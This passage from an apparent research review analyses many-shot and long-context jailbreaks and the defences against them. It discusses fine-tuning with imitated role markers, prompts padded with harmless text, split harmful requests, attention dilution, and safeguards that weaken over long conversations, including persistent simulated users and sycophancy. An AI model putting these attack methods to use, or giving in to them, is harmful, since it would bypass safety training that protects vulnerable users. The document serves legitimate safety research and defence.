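Unfamiliar labels had not protected Claude 2.0 in Anthropic's tests. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful questions after 48 examples with imitated markers, even before any further training, although it still insulted the user most of the time. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small model often failed to understand the new markers. If so, that failure explains some of its resistance, and larger models would resist less.

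### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Each attack example contained 8 to 65 invented exchanges and ended with a refusal or, for insults, a polite answer. Half used the genuine role markers and half used imitations that varied at random. Only the final answer counted towards the training loss, so the model did not learn to produce the bad exchanges. The rest of the set consisted of ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles. The model could solve the puzzles only by learning from examples in the prompt, and they were included to preserve that ability.

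They tested the model on four sets of prompts. Two resembled the training data but used questions the model had not seen, and the other two came from different collections of harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, for 100 attacks of each kind. The prompts contained 48 examples, except in the third set, where longer questions and answers left room for only 28.

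| Test set | Genuine markers, before training | Genuine markers, after | Imitated markers, before | Imitated markers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, similar to training | 44 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful questions, second set | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful questions, third set | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Insults, similar to training | 96 | 0 | 73 | 1 |

GPT-4 Turbo, the second judge, gave nearly the same figures as Claude, except that it counted 54 per cent of the untrained model's replies as insults, while Claude counted 73 per cent. The training worked on all four collections, including the two it had not drawn on.

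The likelihood scores are a more direct test of Anthropic's conclusion. After training, adding examples barely changed the likelihood of a harmful answer on the second and third sets of harmful questions, or of an insult. On the second set, more examples even made a harmful answer slightly less likely. The harmful answer kept gaining probability with length only on the set similar to the training questions, at about half the rate of the untrained model facing imitated markers. This exception is odd, given the similarity to the training questions, and Ackerman and Panickssery do not explain it.

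They also checked whether the training had damaged the model. On 200 harmless requests that looked alarming, the trained model refused significantly fewer than the original, and it refused toxic requests at least as often. To test learning from examples, they gave the model sequences of ones and zeros paired with the words "even" and "odd", with no instructions and up to 64 examples. The trained model did as well as the original. This is some evidence that training can suppress harmful learning from a prompt without weakening the useful kind, which Anthropic had feared would be difficult. But this was a single artificial task, and the training had included puzzles to protect the ability to learn from examples.

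The training's clearest drawback appeared in long, harmless conversations. When Claude compared the two models' replies in real users' conversations, it preferred the original model's 53 per cent of the time and the trained model's 22 per cent. The trained model gave fewer explanations and lists, which Llama had probably learned to include through reinforcement learning. Neither judge rated the trained model's replies significantly less appropriate when reading them one at a time, and scores on a standard test of conversation hardly changed. Ackerman and Panickssery expected that training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix the style.

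The researchers tried other ways to make the speakers easier to tell apart. *Role embeddings*, their earlier interim report, describes adding information about the speaker at every token, an idea the researchers credit to Cem Anil. On Llama 3, this reduced many-shot jailbreaks more than fine-tuning alone, but by April 2025 they could not get it to do so reliably. Adding vectors to the activations of an already trained model either had no effect or disrupted ordinary conversations as well.

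One variation flattened the curves even more by also training the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful answers inside the user's message. This should help the model distinguish its own text from imitations. The model still behaved well in tests, but Ackerman and Panickssery judged the method too dangerous to develop further because they could not rule out that the model was learning the harmful behaviour.

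### Why the results differ

The three attempts used the same basic idea but differed in nearly everything else.

| | Anthropic | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1, mainly 405 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Examples per training prompt | 1 to 10 | Not published | 8 to 65 |
| Role markers in training | Standard format | Not published | Half genuine, half imitated |
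| Longest test of the repair | 30 examples | 256 examples | 48 examples |
| Measure | Likelihood of a harmful answer | Rate of unsafe answers | Both |
| Result | Higher intercept, same exponent | Attack "effectively" neutralised | Exponent near zero on three of four sets |

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to the imitated markers in the training data, and write that a model trained without them did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, because training on many different labels should make a model more likely to learn the general rule that it should not copy bad behaviour from an embedded conversation. But they give no figures for a model trained without the markers, which would be the most useful comparison.

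Prompt length may matter as much. Their longest test prompts were no longer than their longest training prompts, whereas Anthropic tested at up to three times the length it had trained on. Training a model to refuse after 48 examples should make it more likely to refuse at that length. But length is probably not the whole explanation, because Anthropic reported a similar slope across all the lengths it tested, including those covered in training.

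Model size is another possible explanation. Anthropic had found larger exponents in larger models, so a small model may be easier to repair. The difference in measures probably matters less. Ackerman and Panickssery averaged the negative log-likelihood over the tokens of an answer, while Anthropic summed it. Averaging lowers the curve but should leave the exponent nearly unchanged.

*The Illusion of Role Separation*, a 2025 study of how models learn to tell the developer's text from the user's, found that fine-tuned models often relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close a passage was to the start of the text. More varied data reduced this reliance, but mostly by patching one shortcut after another. Llama 3.1 8B could also have learned a shortcut, recognising the look of a many-shot prompt instead of whose behaviour it was seeing. Its success with new questions and markers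 is some evidence against this, but all the attacks used had the same basic structure.

### How long a prompt the repair would survive

On the one set where the curve still fell, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the repaired model would begin to fail at about 256 examples. They based this on earlier tests, from which they judged that jailbreaks begin when the average score per token drops to about 1. The 256 examples would take about 32,000 tokens, four times what they gave as the model's context window, so the attack would not fit.

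They gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, but that was the limit of the original Llama 3 models of April 2024. Llama 3.1, which they tested, has a window of 128,000 tokens, according to Meta. By their own estimate, the attack would fit in that window four times. They could have tested the attack directly instead of stopping at 48 examples.

The estimate itself is very uncertain. For attacks with genuine markers, the fitted line is approximately

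$$\log(\text{score})=0.10-0.011\,\log_2 n,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. The score reaches 1 when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at

$$n=2^{0.10/0.011}\approx 550.$$

The slope for imitated markers, $-0.013$, gives a result of about 200 examples. The slope for genuine markers has a margin of error of ±0.002, which alone puts the result anywhere between about 200 and 2,200 examples. The line is so flat that a tiny change in its slope moves the crossing point a long way.

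The threshold is uncertain too. With imitated markers, the untrained model's score had dropped slightly below 1 at 48 examples, yet it gave an inappropriate answer only about 1 per cent of the time, so a given score evidently doesn't mean the same thing for every prompt format. The forecast is more hopeful for the other three sets, whose flat or rising curves would never reach the threshold unless they began to fall at lengths that nobody tested. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledged that the slope might change on longer prompts but thought this unlikely, because Anthropic's curves had kept their slope into the hundreds of examples. They suggested that training on longer attacks might help if it did change.

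### Tests on newer models

Later training methods reduced the many-shot effect but did not remove it. Chen and colleagues tested two, MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model to stay safe in conversations of several turns but do not specifically target many-shot prompts. On HarmBench, the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.5 per cent to 28.0 per cent with MTSA and 25.0 per cent with MUSE. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, it fell from 39.5 per cent to 16.5 and 14.5 per cent respectively. MUSE also raised Llama's false refusals from 9 to 28 per cent on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look unsafe. Ackerman and Panickssery had avoided such an increase, but no one seems to have compared the two kinds of training on the same test.

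Chen and colleagues label this comparison as using 32 examples, but elsewhere they describe the same undefended rates as the highest across prompts of 32 to 256 examples. Llama's rate peaked at 64 examples and Qwen's at 256. It is therefore unclear how much the rates fell at any particular length.

Their own defence, the single refusal after the user's question, needs no training. It raised Llama's false refusals on XSTest only from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent and hardly affected its general ability. They explain it by treating each harmful example as a small step of fine-tuning. In Llama and Qwen, the activations for a fixed harmful question moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts towards the region typical of harmless ones as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. In their account, a refusal pushes back:

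$$\Delta Z(x)\approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x)+\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x),$$

where $\Delta Z(x)$ is the total shift in the activations for the question $x$, and the two terms on the right are the shifts that the harmful examples and the refusal cause.

The formula cannot be literally right for a refusal that comes after the question. These models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it, so the refusal cannot change the activations for the question, only those at the point where the answer begins. The refusal may work mainly because it is the last example before the model answers, but then it is surprising that the model refuses harmless requests almost as rarely as before.

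Larger and newer models resist the attack better even with no added defence. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 10.7 per cent of harmful requests after 256 examples, and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, answered 12.1 per cent. In Anthropic's test on HarmBench, Claude 2.0 answered 31 per cent after 128 examples, though the prompts and judge were different. The newer models' rates were still rising with the number of examples, and 256 examples fill only a small part of Gemini's million-token window. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on many-shot attacks. No published study seems to have tried Ackerman and Panickssery's method on a much larger model or with hundreds of examples.

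## 2025–2026: long prompts padded with harmless text

Anthropic's study of many-shot jailbreaking did not separate the effect of the harmful examples from the effect of the prompt's length. If the examples weaken refusals, a filter can look for them and training can teach a model to ignore them. But if length alone is enough, a harmless novel or a long tool log could also weaken refusals, and a filter would find nothing suspicious in it. From 2025, several groups tried to separate the two effects, mostly by padding prompts with harmless text.

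### What each explanation predicts

There are three main explanations for why refusals weaken in long prompts. Anthropic's is pattern learning, in which the model continues the behaviour shown by the examples in the prompt. The second is dilution, in which a harmful request has less influence on the decision to refuse as the harmless text around it grows. The third is a general loss of ability, in which models do everything worse on very long inputs, including refusing.

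| Test | Pattern learning | Dilution | General loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace harmful examples with harmless text | Refusals hold | Refusals weaken | Refusals and ordinary work both get worse |
| Use fewer, longer examples in a prompt of the same length | Refusals recover | No change | No change |
| Repeat the request after the long text | Little change | Refusals recover | Unclear |
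| Check the quality of the harmful answers | Good | Good | Poor |

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model. In a looser version of pattern learning, a model shown hundreds of answered questions of any kind becomes more likely to answer the next one. Harmless questions with answers would then weaken refusals too, but essays used as padding would not.

### Harmful examples, harmless examples and meaningless text

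*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (May 2025) directly compares the effects of a prompt's content and length. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, filled with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture of the two, essays, or meaningless imitation Latin. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, leaving out any that models answered when asked plainly, and had GPT-4o judge the replies.

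They concluded that length was the main factor. Harmless examples, essays and meaningless text often weakened refusals as much as harmful examples did, and sometimes more in the Llama models. Examples on a single topic worked about as well as examples on many, although Anthropic had found that variety helped. They suggested that the results might differ because they took their examples from public collections, whereas Anthropic had a model without safety training write new ones.

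To separate the effect of length from that of the number of examples, the researchers filled the same 128,000 tokens with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88, 85 and 80 per cent of the harmful requests respectively, so the number of examples hardly mattered at that length. But when the examples filled only a sixteenth of that space, the model answered 6 per cent of requests after long examples, 2 per cent after medium ones and 68 per cent after short ones. Length can't explain these differences, because it was the same in all three cases.

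The success rate typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, declined over most of the remaining range as added text made the model safer, and rebounded close to the maximum length. The early peak came at about a page of text, so it has little to do with long prompts. In the test with medium examples, Llama 3.1 70B answered 3 per cent of requests after no examples and 49 per cent after two. It answered about 4 per cent or fewer at every step from 8 examples to 256, then 85 per cent after 512.

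Most of these runs, however, also included an instruction telling the model to set its safety rules aside. The group chose this instruction because it showed all three phases clearly. With an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the early peak disappeared. The table shows the percentage of requests each model answered after harmful examples when given the ordinary instruction.

| Model | No examples | About 64,000 tokens | About 128,000 tokens |
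|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 10.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | 4.0 | 78.0 |

Most of the models kept refusing until the prompt nearly filled the context window, and three of the six rarely complied even then. The group tested harmless and meaningless padding only together with the hostile instruction, so the results show that padding can help another jailbreak work, but not that it can defeat refusals by itself.

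The content of the examples also mattered more than the group's conclusion suggests. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B answered 85 per cent of requests after harmful examples, 68 per cent after an even mixture and 33 per cent after harmless ones, which is the order that pattern learning predicts. Qwen 2.5 7B did not follow this order, answering 87, 50 and 71 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the group tested with Google's filters switched off, answered 31 per cent of requests after the longest set of harmful examples but less than 1 per cent after the longest set of essays, which was lower than with no padding.

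The examples also seem to have used plain speaker labels instead of the models' own role markers. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3.1 8B mostly ignored harmful examples with imitated markers. If the same happened here, the experiment understates the effect of pattern learning and makes length look more important by comparison.

Another result supports the looser version of pattern learning. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B before Meta's fine-tuning and found that harmful examples weakened it while harmless ones did not. In the fine-tuned model, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta's training may have taught the model to resist the influence of harmful answers in the prompt but not of helpful ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since essays and imitation Latin contain no answers to imitate.

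### Failures near the maximum length

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) also found failures close to the input limit, in models with much smaller context windows. The researchers lengthened the harmful material in a prompt while keeping its meaning almost the same. Gemma, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo gave slightly fewer harmful responses as the material grew, because they became confused and, for example, asked the user to stop repeating it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more, but only when the material approached the maximum input length.

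Llama 2 was built for prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, and the original Llama 3 for up to about 8,000. Llama 3.1 70B handled prompts of those lengths safely under an ordinary instruction and failed near 128,000. The failures appear near the maximum length each model was built for, where developers probably supply the least training data of any kind. If sheer length were responsible, the failures should appear at roughly the same number of tokens in each model.

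### Long documents on the subject of the request

Padding experiments use text unrelated to the request, but people usually add a long document because they want to ask about it. Two groups built tests with nearly identical names for that situation. For *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had annotators collect web documents on subjects such as fraud and self-harm, then write instructions that might draw an unsafe answer. The resulting 1,543 cases average 5,424 words. They tested 16 models on each instruction with and without its document. The table shows the percentage of cases that some of the models handled safely.

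| Model | Instruction alone | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2 | 13.4 |

All 16 models became less safe, but the scoring method exaggerates the drop. It counted a case with a document as safe only if the model answered safely twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. Even if the document had no effect, a model that is safe 74 per cent of the time would pass two independent trials only 55 per cent of the time ($0.74^2\approx0.55$). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B fell well below that, so most of Llama's drop and a good part of GPT-4o's are probably real.

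Lu and colleagues then varied content and length separately. With the length fixed, they compared random words, a document on another harmful subject, and the relevant document. All four models in this test were least safe with the relevant document. The difference was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and small for the two Llama 3.1 models.

The group varied the length by cutting long documents into paragraphs and keeping the most relevant ones first. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and its smaller version became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Dilution fits the Llama result but not the GPT-4o result, since 500 words of relevant text do little to dilute an instruction. A relevant document may instead make a harmful request look like an ordinary task, such as summarising a text. Liu, Zhu and colleagues saw something similar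 in 2023, when LLaVA-1.5 answered harmful questions paired with a related picture but refused them when the picture was unrelated.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) released the other benchmark, also titled *LongSafety*, with 17,000 safety training examples averaging about 41,000 tokens. They tested models with multiple-choice questions about long texts, counting how often a model chose the safe and relevant response. They also fine-tuned two models on different data mixtures, each of which, in the table, included ordinary long-document training data.

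| Safety data in the mixture | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| Public set of short examples (HH-RLHF) | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| Public set of short examples (BeaverTails) | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| The group's questions without their long texts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The group's questions with their long texts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that a developer cannot make a model safe on long inputs by training it on a mix of short safety examples and ordinary long ones. Their figures support this, but the type of question seems to matter more than the length. In each model, about two thirds of the improvement came from their questions alone, and adding the long texts gave another 4 to 5 points. Multiple-choice questions also measure only whether a model recognises the safe answer, and it may still write something else.

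### Agents that lost their ability and their refusals

Few of these experiments checked whether the models could still do ordinary work at the same lengths. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, did so with agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine. They took harmful and harmless versions of tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark for agents, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. To keep task difficulty from affecting the results, they used the easiest tasks, with detailed instructions.

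Padding affected refusal rates differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks with no padding and about 40 per cent with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80 per cent with no padding and fewer as padding was added. Its rate fell to about 10 per cent according to the study's summary, but only to half the starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and more often near its length limit.

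The models also became less capable, long before the padding filled their advertised context windows. GPT-4.1-nano can accept a million tokens, yet its score on harmless tasks dropped from 80 to 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens of padding. Grok 4 Fast can accept two million, but its scores on harmful and harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and its score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000. At that point its lower refusal rate was of little use to an attacker, because the agent could no longer complete the tasks.

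This is good evidence that some models became less capable in general, and it makes refusal rates hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may decline for that reason, and a judge may count the reply as a refusal. Coherent text did less damage than random tokens, and a string of other task descriptions did the most, at least in GPT-4.1-nano. The study covered only four models, and the group reached three of them through an outside service that may have added its own filters.

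### Requests that the model has to piece together

A general loss of ability can't explain failures in which the model does the difficult part of the work correctly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested this with 15 models, 100 harmful requests and prompts padded with text from books. In one version, the request appeared word for word in the text. In the others, the researchers split it into pieces and ended the prompt with a neutral question that required the model to combine them. The table gives the average percentage of replies that did not fulfil the harmful request.

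| How the prompt gave the request | No padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 96 | 95 |
| Two pieces to combine | 60 | 46 | 45 |
| Three pieces, each depending on the last | 54 | 43 | 41 |
| Four pieces with a missing link to infer | 52 | 40 | 40 |

Most of the fall happened without padding, because the model had to infer the request. Padding lowered the average for split requests by another 13 points, and nearly all of that drop occurred by 16,000 tokens. The effect of length varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next became safer on split requests as the padding grew. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 was the safest model, with 75 to 82 per cent of its replies safe, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

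These figures count vague or confused replies as safe, as well as refusals. The researchers therefore checked whether GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, could reconstruct harmless requests built in the same way. It succeeded 95 to 100 per cent of the time when the request was in pieces, even at 64,000 tokens. When harmful requests were split into four pieces at that length, only 40 per cent of its replies were safe, so it often failed to refuse requests it could reconstruct.

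The same check casts some doubt on the high scores for requests stated outright. GPT-oss-20b found a harmless request placed whole in the text 95 per cent of the time with no padding but 75 per cent at 64,000 tokens. It may have given some safe replies to harmful requests only because it missed them.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answered helped. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe replies to 12 per cent of split requests on its lowest reasoning setting, 40 per cent on the middle one and 63 per cent on the highest. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b shows that most of its low-effort replies failed because the model assembled the request without identifying it as harmful. Mismatched generalisation fits this well, since nearly all refusal examples state the harmful request openly. The two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model still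 failed on many split requests, and they refused 36 and 41 per cent of harmless questions, up from 1.6 per cent before that training.

### How far dilution goes

Dilution has a plausible mechanism in the model's attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If $S$ is the set of tokens in the harmful request and $R$ is all the rest, the request's share is

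$$A_S=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i\in S}e^{z_i}+\sum_{j\in R}e^{z_j}}.$$

If every token scored the same, a request of 50 tokens would get 5 per cent of the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 0.05 per cent in a prompt of 100,000. But a model can learn to score important tokens higher. If each token in the request scored 7.6 above the padding, it would get about 2,000 times as much attention as a padding token, and the request would get half the attention even in the longer prompt. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) adds that new text also changes the scores themselves, so the formula alone does not prove that attention to a passage falls as the prompt grows.

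The evidence is clearer for guard classifiers such as Llama Guard. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) attributed most of these classifiers' failures on long inputs to dilution. For chat models, the best test is whether repeating the request restores refusals. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tried this with 11 models that take images, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They gave the models harmful requests about pictures, with and without tools for enlarging or reading the image. With tools, the average share of harmful requests the models failed to refuse rose from 32 per cent to 38 per cent, and it rose for every model.

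Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it called no tool and became more common with each call. Dilution by accumulating tool results may explain this. But the models chose how many calls to make, and a model already inclined to help would call more tools, so the calls may be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause.

The repetition test avoids this problem. Takehi and colleagues repeated the original request and image just before the final answer, and failures fell by 7.6 per cent on average. If that figure is a proportion of the failure rate, the repetition undid about half of the rise that the tools had caused. This recovery is consistent with dilution, though a repeated request might also help simply because it comes last. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) also found that the position of a harmful request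 in a long prompt affects whether a model refuses it.

The group's second possible cause is that tool results lead the model to describe what it has found. When a model with tools refused, 52 per cent of its replies opened with a summary of the image and 10 per cent opened with a safety concern, compared with 26 per cent without tools. What the tool returned made almost no difference to the failure rate, which was 34.2 per cent with a fake enlarging tool that gave back the original picture and 34.0 per cent with the real one.

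Research on ordinary long-document tasks also suggests that the kind of text matters more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that when models search a long text for a fact, passages that compete with the right one cause most of the decline as the text gets longer. If refusals work the same way, a long novel should weaken them much less than a short document on the subject of the request, or a long run of examples in which the assistant complies. That would fit the steep early fall that Lu and colleagues measured in GPT-4o, and the test of 15 models in which 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from books lowered the safety of plainly stated requests by only 5 points.

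## 2025–2026: safeguards that weaken over long conversations

A chat model processes the whole conversation each time a user sends a message, so a long conversation is a long prompt written in turns by the user and the model. Unlike padded test prompts, which are mostly unrelated text, a conversation usually stays close to the user's concerns. Much of it is the model's own earlier answers, under genuine role markers. It can grow very long without anyone trying to defeat the model's refusals.

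### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

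OpenAI's August statement describes ChatGPT in general and contains no admission about any particular case. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* (Edwards, 2025) reported that the statement came after The New York Times covered a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide in April after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI later denied responsibility in response to a wrongful-death suit over a US teenager and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* reported that a court had joined several such cases into one proceeding in California and that lawyers planned to file more. OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts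 emerged in court.

OpenAI gave no figures in August and did not say how long a conversation has to be before the safeguards weaken. The admission is still credible, because the company can study real conversations and had little reason to report a weakness that did not exist. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm, and it also used classifiers to block answers that broke the rules. It acknowledged that these classifiers sometimes let such answers through, usually because they underestimated how serious the content was.

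### Scores on long conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first figures two months later. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable on a set of long conversations, which it had built from real-world scenarios and selected for being likely to go wrong. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader judged the new version of GPT-5 compliant with OpenAI's rules 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the August version.

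OpenAI took these measurements on its own tests, and the right answer is often debatable. Clinicians who rated answers on sensitive subjects agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Small failure rates also matter because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share still held in February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, it would amount to over 1.3 million people a week.

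OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addressed a related failure, in which a request looks ordinary by itself but not after earlier signs of distress. The model has to connect the two, much as models had to assemble the split requests in the tests of reasoning models. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so the 50 per cent could mean a rise from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30.

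Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI now tests its models with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that 96.7 per cent of the June 2026 default model's replies about self-harm followed the company's rules, compared with 90.1 per cent for its August successor. OpenAI saw no such decline in live trials and was investigating the difference. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger emerges from the context.

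In December 2025 Anthropic published results on how its Claude models responded to single messages and conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model responded appropriately when tested without the standing instructions that Anthropic normally adds.

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
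| Conversation of several turns | 56 | 78 | 86 |
| Real conversation begun by an older model | 36 | 73 | 91 |

The first two rows don't show the effect of length alone, because the conversation test was also stricter. It checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered help without being overbearing. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. The three models were within two points of each other on single messages but up to 30 points apart on conversations, so a developer who tested only single messages would have missed most of the difference.

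For the last row, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared as feedback and had newer models continue them from partway through. Older Claude models had written the earlier answers, some of which were inappropriate. Anthropic explains that a model reads those answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Ackerman and Panickssery gave nearly the same explanation for why invented exchanges work better with genuine role markers.

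The same method gave much worse results for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Given a broad set of older conversations, Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5 per cent and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37 per cent. Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive in testing. Yet Opus 4.5 did very well at avoiding sycophancy when another model simulated a user over dozens of exchanges. A model that avoids flattery from the start can therefore still have trouble stopping once a conversation is full of it.

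### A simulated user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured what happens when a user won't accept a refusal. They tested three open models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of each model played the user and was told to keep pursuing a fixed harmful goal, either specialised medical advice that should come from a professional or dangerous information about weapons. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

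They counted messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 its fifty-first. Up to depth 11 they generated two alternatives at every message, which gave 2,048 complete conversations, and repeated this ten times for each model and goal. This doubling is impossible for much longer conversations, so for depth 101 they sampled 2,500 separate conversations per model and goal. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

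| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

These are the shares of safe replies at each depth, so the decline is not just the result of more attempts giving more chances of success. On average, the share fell by about 47 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 19 over the next 45.

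Length probably did not cause the early fall, since six replies take up only a few pages. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, kept refusing under an ordinary instruction, even at the end of the longest many-shot prompts. The requests and judges differed, but a persistent user seems to have been far more effective against this model than a very long prompt. One possible reason is that the model's own concessions in a conversation carry the genuine assistant marker, which the examples in those prompts seem to have lacked.

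It's tempting to suppose that one concession decides the rest of the conversation. A rough calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that at every exchange a model has the same chance $q$ of giving in, and that once it has given in it never refuses again. If $s_0$ is the share of safe first replies, the share after $k$ more exchanges is

$$s_k=s_0(1-q)^k.$$

The average fell from 96 to 49 per cent over five exchanges, which gives $q\approx 0.125$. At that rate, only about 0.1 per cent of replies would be safe after 50 exchanges, but the measured average was about 30 per cent. Either the models often went back to refusing, or some conversations were much more resistant than others.

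Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user had become more aggressive. Judging by Llama Guard's labels, the user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies kept getting worse. After depth 30 to 40, Llama Guard labelled about half or more of the user's messages safe for much of the conversation. The earlier requests and concessions may therefore have influenced later replies. But a user can pursue a harmful goal indirectly through messages that look harmless, and Salmani and Lewis state that their result does not show accumulated context to be the only cause. Conversation length, repeated requests and the model's earlier answers all grew together, and they did not compare these conversations with equally long ones about something harmless.

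The study covers two requests and relies on one automated judge, which may be influenced by the rest of a hostile conversation. Judges can also disagree about what counts as unsafe medical advice. Salmani and Lewis call their results a proof of concept and don't estimate how common the decline is across harmful requests.

### Drift away from the assistant character

Research on what happens inside models suggests a possible reason why safeguards weaken over long conversations. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text in the voices of many kinds of people and characters, and later training makes it speak as one of them, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model can slip out of that character during a conversation. They did the work through Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a separate research programme.

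They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answered the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over its answers to get one vector for each role, and did the same for its answers as its ordinary self. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction,

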